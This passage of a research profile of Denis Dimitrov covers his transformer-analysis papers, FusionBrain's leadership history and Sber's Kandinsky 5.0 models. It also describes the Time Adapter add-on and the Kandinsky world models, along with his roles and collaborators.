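The paper also measures intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the vectors really occupy. A tangled thread in a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, though the room has three. One method the paper cites uses nearest-neighbour distances, as does Dimitrov's work with Bulinski. For each point, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest to get a ratio $\mu$. If the data locally fill $d$ dimensions evenly, $\log\mu$ has mean $1/d$, so an average of 0.1 implies about ten dimensions.

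The team compared encoders, which process a whole text at once, with decoders, which predict the next token. In decoders, anisotropy followed a bell-shaped curve, peaking in the middle layers, while in encoders it was more even. Intrinsic dimension rose early in training and fell towards the end, which the team interpreted as a sign that the model was compressing its representations. They warned that the patterns might not hold for every transformer and that their effect on performance was still largely unexplored. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the paper.

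The second paper asks how much each layer of a decoder really does. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the vectors before and after each layer in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They measured how well a linear map could reproduce the change. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of vectors, centred and scaled to a total squared length of 1, a score of this kind is

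$$1-\min_A \|XA-Y\|^2 ,$$

where $A$ is any matrix. The score is 1 if a linear map reproduces the layer perfectly. The team found scores of about 0.99.

The linearity score can be high even if the layers do something complicated, because each layer adds its output to its input, so $y = x + f(x)$. If $f(x)$ is a tenth as long as $x$ and completely unpredictable from it, copying $x$ already gives a score of about 0.99. The team found this kind of effect. The layers' outputs were consistently small, and linearity fell when the team left out the copied input.

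The experiments with altered models are therefore better evidence. According to AIRI, replacing 5–10% of the layers with linear maps, or about two or three layers in a 32-layer model, had no significant effect on results. The team also trained small models with a penalty on linearity, which made them less linear and improved their scores on the Tiny Stories and SuperGLUE benchmarks. So at least some of the linearity seems to be wasted capacity.

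### Who led FusionBrain?

The sources name three heads of FusionBrain, and Dimitrov is not one of them:

- **2022:** The author notes to *Many heads but one brain*, in final form that November, have Aleksandr Petiushko leading the FusionBrain group at AIRI. Math-Net.Ru's *Petiushko, Aleksandr Alexandrovich* has the same wording without a date. But AIRI's annual report for 2022 names Tatiana Shavrina as head of both the FusionBrain and language-processing groups.
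- **2023:** AIRI lists Andrey Kuznetsov as head of FusionBrain and Dimitrov as its scientific consultant. Kuznetsov's own profile also has him heading the laboratory since 2023.
- **2024:** AIRI lists Kuznetsov as head of the laboratory and Dimitrov as scientific advisor.
- **2025:** Dimitrov's Startup Village biography calls him a scientific consultant at AIRI.

These can all be true. Shavrina probably took over from Petiushko during 2022, and the author notes, which went to the journal that September, may have been slightly out of date. Kuznetsov then succeeded Shavrina. "Consultant" and "advisor" are probably two translations of the same Russian title.

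Dimitrov's title of scientific consultant doesn't rule out a leading role, since AIRI also gave Elena Tutubalina that title while she headed a research group. But AIRI named Kuznetsov as the head of FusionBrain in its lists of group heads for 2023 and 2024, so any description of Dimitrov as head of the laboratory is probably wrong. His main job was at Sber. The same author notes from November 2022 list him as its lead for computer vision and multimodal research and include no post at AIRI.

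It is unclear whether he still advises AIRI in late 2026, because the 2025 biography is the latest source for the title.

His papers often list both Sber AI and AIRI, but this is weak evidence of what he did at either. *Many heads but one brain* lists Mark Potanin and Denis Karachev under AIRI alone, though their author notes list Potanin as working for MetaQuotes in Cyprus and Karachev for a company called OCRV. An affiliation shows that an author had some link with an institution and that the institution shares the credit, but not who employed the author or paid for the work. Sber and SberCloud supplied the processors for this paper.

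### His main collaborators

Kuznetsov worked with Dimitrov on GHOST, Kandinsky, FusionBrain and both papers on language models. Before working on image generation, he wrote a 2013 doctoral thesis on detecting faked satellite images. He has been an executive director at Sber AI since 2022.

The order of names on their papers fits their separate jobs. Dimitrov is listed last, in the supervisor's place, on the main Kandinsky papers, but on OmniFusion and the two language-model papers Kuznetsov is last and Dimitrov second to last. An exception is *OmniDialog*, a 2024 test of models that handle text, images and sound, which lists Dimitrov last.

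Anton Razzhigaev, of AIRI and the Moscow university Skoltech, is first author on both language-model papers, *OmniDialog*, and the Kandinsky 2.1 paper. He has worked with Dimitrov since at least 2022, when they published a method for generating images with less computation by merging pixels into longer units, as language models do with letters.

Elizaveta Goncharova, of AIRI and HSE University, is the first author of the OmniFusion paper and a co-author of the 2022 project description and both language-model papers. She and Dimitrov also contributed to *MERA*, a set of 21 tasks for testing language models in Russian.

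Ivan Oseledets, a mathematician and AIRI's chief executive since 2023, shares Dimitrov's interest in making model training more efficient. Both worked on *Few-Bit Backward*, a paper that describes a way to reduce the memory needed for training by storing approximations of certain derivatives. AIRI put the reduction at 5–10% with no loss of accuracy. They also worked on eco2AI, a tool that estimates the carbon emissions of machine learning. The eco2AI paper has 112 citations, by far the most of any on Dimitrov's Math-Net.Ru page.

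Petiushko had a much smaller part in Dimitrov's work. He graduated in 2006 from the same Moscow State University faculty as Dimitrov, but the FusionBrain competition is the only project on which the two appear as co-authors.

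## His present post at Sberbank and his public statements

Dimitrov has been a managing director at Sberbank since at least October 2024, but the rest of his title varies by source. His 2025 Startup Village biography called him "managing director in data science - head" at Kandinsky Lab, the Sber team behind Kandinsky 5.0. It also said he ran the "Kandinsky Basic Models Department", where "basic" is probably a translation of the Russian term for foundation models. On 15 September 2026, CNews carried a Sberbank press release that called him CTO of Kandinsky and managing director for data research. A 2 December release again called him managing director for data research and placed him in the bank's generative video division, according to CNews' *Сбербанк выпустил открытую модель мира Kandinsky WM 1.5* (2026).

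None of these sources reports a change of job. "Data science" and "data research" translate the same Russian phrase, and "head" and "CTO" could both describe the person who leads the technical side of Kandinsky. The December title omits "CTO", but press releases often shorten titles, so he may still hold that post. The division's name could reflect a reorganisation at the bank. He has most likely done much the same job since 2025.

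Judging by job titles, Dimitrov probably ranks between Anton Frolov and Andrey Ivanyuta. Frolov, a senior vice-president, heads the bank's whole generative AI block, according to CNews. Ivanyuta leads the Kandinsky World Model team, Мулько (2026) reported in *В "Сбере" рассказали о новой ИИ-модели Kandinsky WM 1.5*.

### Kandinsky 5.0

The best evidence of what he does is the contributor list in *Kandinsky 5.0*, Kandinsky Lab's technical report of 20 November 2025. It names 36 people and gives Dimitrov alone the role of "Project Supervisor". Below him are five track leaders, including Vladimir Arkhipkin, and then the people who built the models and prepared the data. Andrey Kuznetsov, who seems to have led the earlier Kandinsky models jointly with Dimitrov, appears only in the acknowledgements, under FusionBrain.

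Kandinsky 5.0 consists of six models in three lines. The times below are for one image or one ten-second clip on a single Nvidia H100 processor:

| Line | Parameters | Output | Longest side | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Lite | 6 billion | Images from text, edits to existing images | 1,408 pixels | 13 seconds |
| Video Lite | 2 billion | Clips of up to 10 seconds, from text or a first frame | 768 pixels | 3.7 minutes |
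| Video Pro | 19 billion | Clips of up to 10 seconds, from text or a first frame | 1,408 pixels | 54 minutes |

They are the first Kandinsky models to use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In its usual form, training mixes a picture or clip $x_0$ with noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line,

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\varepsilon ,$$

and the network learns to predict the line's direction, $\varepsilon-x_0$. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps.

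Training had up to four stages. The first, pre-training, used more than 500 million images and 250 million video scenes, with captions written mostly by other AI models. The video models began with small still images and moved on to clips of increasing length and resolution. For Video Pro, 77% of the later tasks were to make a clip from text, 21% to continue from a first frame and 2% to make a still image.

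The second stage, fine-tuning, used a much smaller set of examples picked by people, including specialists in art and cinematography. The strictest version kept only 2,833 of 93,296 candidate video scenes. When the team fine-tuned the image model on the whole set at once, its pictures still looked unrealistic and followed descriptions less well than before. The team therefore sorted the examples into nine themes, such as people, animals and food, trained separate copies of the model on them and averaged the copies' weights. This also worked for video, where the separate copies tended to produce visual errors but their average was stable.

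The third stage, distillation, made the video models faster. Normally the network runs 100 times for each clip. A first round of distillation halved this to 50 without a visible loss of quality. A second round cut it to 16 but lowered picture quality, which further training partly restored. The "Flash" version of Video Pro makes a ten-second clip in under ten minutes instead of 54. In the team's tests, the Flash version of Video Lite was moderately worse than the original, especially in fine detail and on complex prompts.

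Only the image model went through the fourth stage, reinforcement learning. This usually requires people to say which of two pictures is better, but the team found a shortcut. They assumed that a real photograph from the hand-picked set beats a picture from the fine-tuned model, which in turn beats one from the pre-trained model. They used such pairs to train a reward model $R$, which estimates the probability that the first of two pictures is better. The generator then learned to minimise

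$$L = 1-R(x_{\text{gen}},x_{\text{real}},y)+0.02\sum_t\|v_{\text{RL}}-v_{\text{SFT}}\|^2 ,$$

where $x_{\text{gen}}$ is its own picture, $x_{\text{real}}$ a real one and $y$ the description. The sum compares the network's predictions with those it made before this stage, which keeps the model from drifting too far. It is a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the subject of Dimitrov's second paper with Bulinski, but here the team can compute it directly from the two networks and doesn't need to estimate it from neighbour distances.

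The shortcut saves a lot of labelling, but the reward model learns to score higher whatever resembles the chosen photographs, which is not quite the same as what users would prefer.

### Faster attention

To reduce the number of token comparisons, the problem Dimitrov had described in his 2024 slides, the team developed NABLA (neighborhood adaptive block-level attention). It also has its own paper, with Dimitrov as the last of nine authors. NABLA makes a cheap estimate of which parts of a video affect each other and skips the other comparisons:

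1. Divide each frame into patches of 8 by 8 tokens, so that each block has 64 tokens, and average the vectors that attention would compare.
2. Compare the averages. A video with 64,000 tokens has 1,000 blocks, so this takes a million comparisons instead of about 4.1 billion.
3. Convert the results to probabilities. For each block, keep the most relevant blocks until their probabilities reach a chosen total, and drop the rest.
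4. Compute ordinary attention between the remaining pairs of blocks.

The selection adapts to the video and to each attention head (one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel). Earlier methods used a fixed pattern, such as a window around each token, and could miss links between distant parts of a scene.

Removing 90% of the comparisons made training and generation up to 2.7 times faster, and the team found no loss of quality in automated or human tests. The gain is less than tenfold because attention is only part of the network's computation. For example, if attention took about 70% of the original time, cutting that part tenfold would make the whole process 2.7 times faster.

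### How it compared with other models

The team had raters compare pairs of videos from different models. The raters first judged how the videos looked and moved, without seeing the prompt, and then how well each video followed the prompt. In the largest test, which compared Video Lite with OpenAI's Sora, 44 raters made about 65,000 judgements and agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

Video Lite clearly improved on Kandinsky 4.1, scoring 0.73 for motion and 0.59 for visual quality, where 0.5 is a tie. It scored 0.50 for following prompts. It beat three versions of Wan, an open model from Alibaba, on visual quality and motion but was weaker at following prompts. This is still a good result, since the largest Wan models have several times as many parameters. Video Pro also beat Google's Veo 3 on visual quality and motion, but Veo 3 followed prompts significantly better.

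The team blames this weakness mainly on the text encoder, which reads at most 256 tokens of a description. Kandinsky's scores for visual quality may also be too high. Raters judged visual quality without seeing the prompt, so a model could score well with an attractive scene that was simpler than the one the user wanted. The team ran these tests itself, so they are not independent evidence.

### Time Adapter

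Video models often get the speed of events wrong. A ball that should fall in a fraction of a second may take several seconds, and rain may move in jerks. Time Adapter, the Kandinsky team's add-on for existing video models, addresses this by letting users set the frame rate (from 15 to 60 frames per second) and the pace of events at each moment, alongside the usual prompt. The team presented a paper on it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, before Sberbank publicised it in a press release in September 2026. Sberbank released the code under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and change it.

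The add-on is less than 1% of the size of the main model. The team trained it on 40,000 videos of people in motion and slow natural processes such as fog and waves. Some of the videos had their speed altered, and the add-on learned to tell real speeds from altered ones.

*Making Time Editable in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares two training methods. One leaves the main model unchanged, and the other retrains it too. Most of the tests used Wan 2.2, because it is stable at several frame rates, with Kandinsky 5.0 Lite as a further check. In one example, a girl smiles at the camera, turns and leaves. Raising the frame rate from 24 to 60 made her move about twice as fast, so the setting also controlled speed in this example. With an ordinary camera, a higher frame rate makes motion smoother without speeding it up.

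Dimitrov commented on Time Adapter in Sberbank's press release. He said that until now only the prompt's wording had set the speed of events, and it had been hard to influence the real dynamics of a video. He added that the add-on lets a model understand how processes unfold over time and set a natural rhythm in any scene, instead of memorising ready-made templates.

"Any scene" goes further than the evidence. The paper's tests cover human actions and natural processes, the same two kinds of video as the training data. They don't show how well the add-on handles other subjects, such as machines or traffic.

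### World models

Sberbank released Kandinsky WM 1.0 in August 2026 to generate videos for training machines, where timing and physics matter more. The model is Kandinsky 5.0 Video Lite with extra training on footage from robots, driverless cars and industrial processes, according to CNews' *Нейросеть Kandinsky обучит роботов законам физики* (2026). It presumably takes the same input as Video Lite, a description with or without a first frame.

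It produces clips of about five seconds, each showing a single action, such as picking up an object or changing lanes. Robot and vehicle developers can use them to train their systems on events that are rare or dangerous to film, such as crashes and equipment failures. NewsProm (2026) reported in *Нейросеть Kandinsky будет создавать видео для обучения роботов* that Sber's robotics centre was already using the models in August, as was AIRI in its road simulator. The article describes WM 1.0 as a first step towards full world models, which can simulate how a scene develops over time.

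Kandinsky WM 1.5, released on 2 December 2026, is closer to that goal because it responds to actions. It takes in a driver's steering, acceleration and braking, and generates the resulting view from the car's camera. Sberbank intends it for making training data for self-driving systems and testing them in rare or dangerous situations. The bank also presented a driving simulator based on the model. Both WM 1.0 and WM 1.5 are open under the MIT licence.

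Ivanyuta told Мулько that the team used data on car accidents, and that the model now works almost in real time and can keep generating indefinitely. That is much faster than the Flash version of Video Lite, which in November 2025 needed 35 seconds on an H100 to make a five-second clip. Ivanyuta's team plans to shrink the model until it can run in a car. A car in a difficult situation could then simulate several possible responses before choosing one.

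These uses require accurate physics as well as realistic pictures. If the model mispredicts how far a car slides after braking, a self-driving system could pass a test that it should fail. *Kandinsky 5.0* lists complex physical interactions as a weakness of its models, with occasional errors in sequences longer than ten seconds. Training on driving footage may have reduced this problem, but a model that runs indefinitely has more time to make errors.

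### Current products

Most users see the Kandinsky models in GigaChat, Sber's AI assistant. In October 2026 Sber added Kandinsky 6.0 Video, which generates five-second Full HD clips with matching speech, music and other sound. Kandinsky 6.5 followed on 26 November, according to CNews' *«Сбер» представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео* (2026). Version 6.5 can combine people, objects and places from several photographs in one clip, and it lets users set the first and last frames. Clips can be up to ten seconds long, at up to 2K resolution.

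### His own views and those of his team

Dimitrov's comment on Time Adapter is his clearest statement on how video models should treat time, but it comes from a press release, and companies often draft or edit such quotations. His 2024 slides are probably closer to his own words. According to his Startup Village biography, he also shares AI and machine learning news on a Telegram channel, Dendi Math&AI.

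His personal view of open release is less clear. Frolov, not Dimitrov, said in Sberbank's October announcement that developers would get Kandinsky 6.0 Video free and without restrictions. Dimitrov did supervise the release of Kandinsky 5.0's code and weights under the MIT licence, so he at least helped carry out the open-release policy. It is unclear whether he has published views on misuse, regulation or AI risk.

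The ethics section of *Kandinsky 5.0* discusses misuse, but it states the whole team's position. The team deliberately left out built-in content filters, arguing that this encourages innovation and critical engagement with the technology. It forbids using the models for disinformation, harassment or anything illegal, and puts the main responsibility on users. It also admits that prompts such as "teacher" or "smart person" often produce stereotypes.

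The ban on misuse is weak because the MIT licence itself doesn't restrict what people may do with the models, and the released code, which has no filters, does nothing to prevent it. The report is also inconsistent, because its overview says it will describe "runtime safeguards", but the ethics section explains why the team chose not to build in filters.

The evidence on Russian culture also comes from joint work. Vasilev, Agafonova and colleagues (2025), with Dimitrov as the last of seven authors, created *RusCode*, a test of how well image generators depict Russian culture. They argue that many generators favour English-speaking cultures and ignore or misrepresent others, which can spread prejudice or cause unintended insult. The test has 1,250 Russian prompts with English translations, in 19 categories, covering subjects such as art, folk traditions, famous people, nature and scientific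 achievements. People compared the pictures that popular generators made from these prompts side by side.

At least five of RusCode's seven authors, including Dimitrov, had also worked on Kandinsky 3, so they were helping to define a test for their own kind of product. The Kandinsky team also trains its models on Russian culture. For Kandinsky 5.0, annotators selected 768,555 images and 229,504 video scenes on the subject and described them by hand in Russian. A good RusCode score for Kandinsky would therefore be weaker evidence than the same score on an outside test, though the prompts could still reveal mistakes that general tests miss.

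### Awards

Dimitrov was named to Forbes's "30 Under 30" in the Science and Technology category in 2024, according to his Startup Village biography. The biography also says he took part that year in the third season of an exhibition called "Science in Faces". It is the only source used here for both claims, and the award still needs to be checked against Forbes's list. The biography gives his h-index as 12 in 2025, meaning 12 of his papers had at least 12 citations each.
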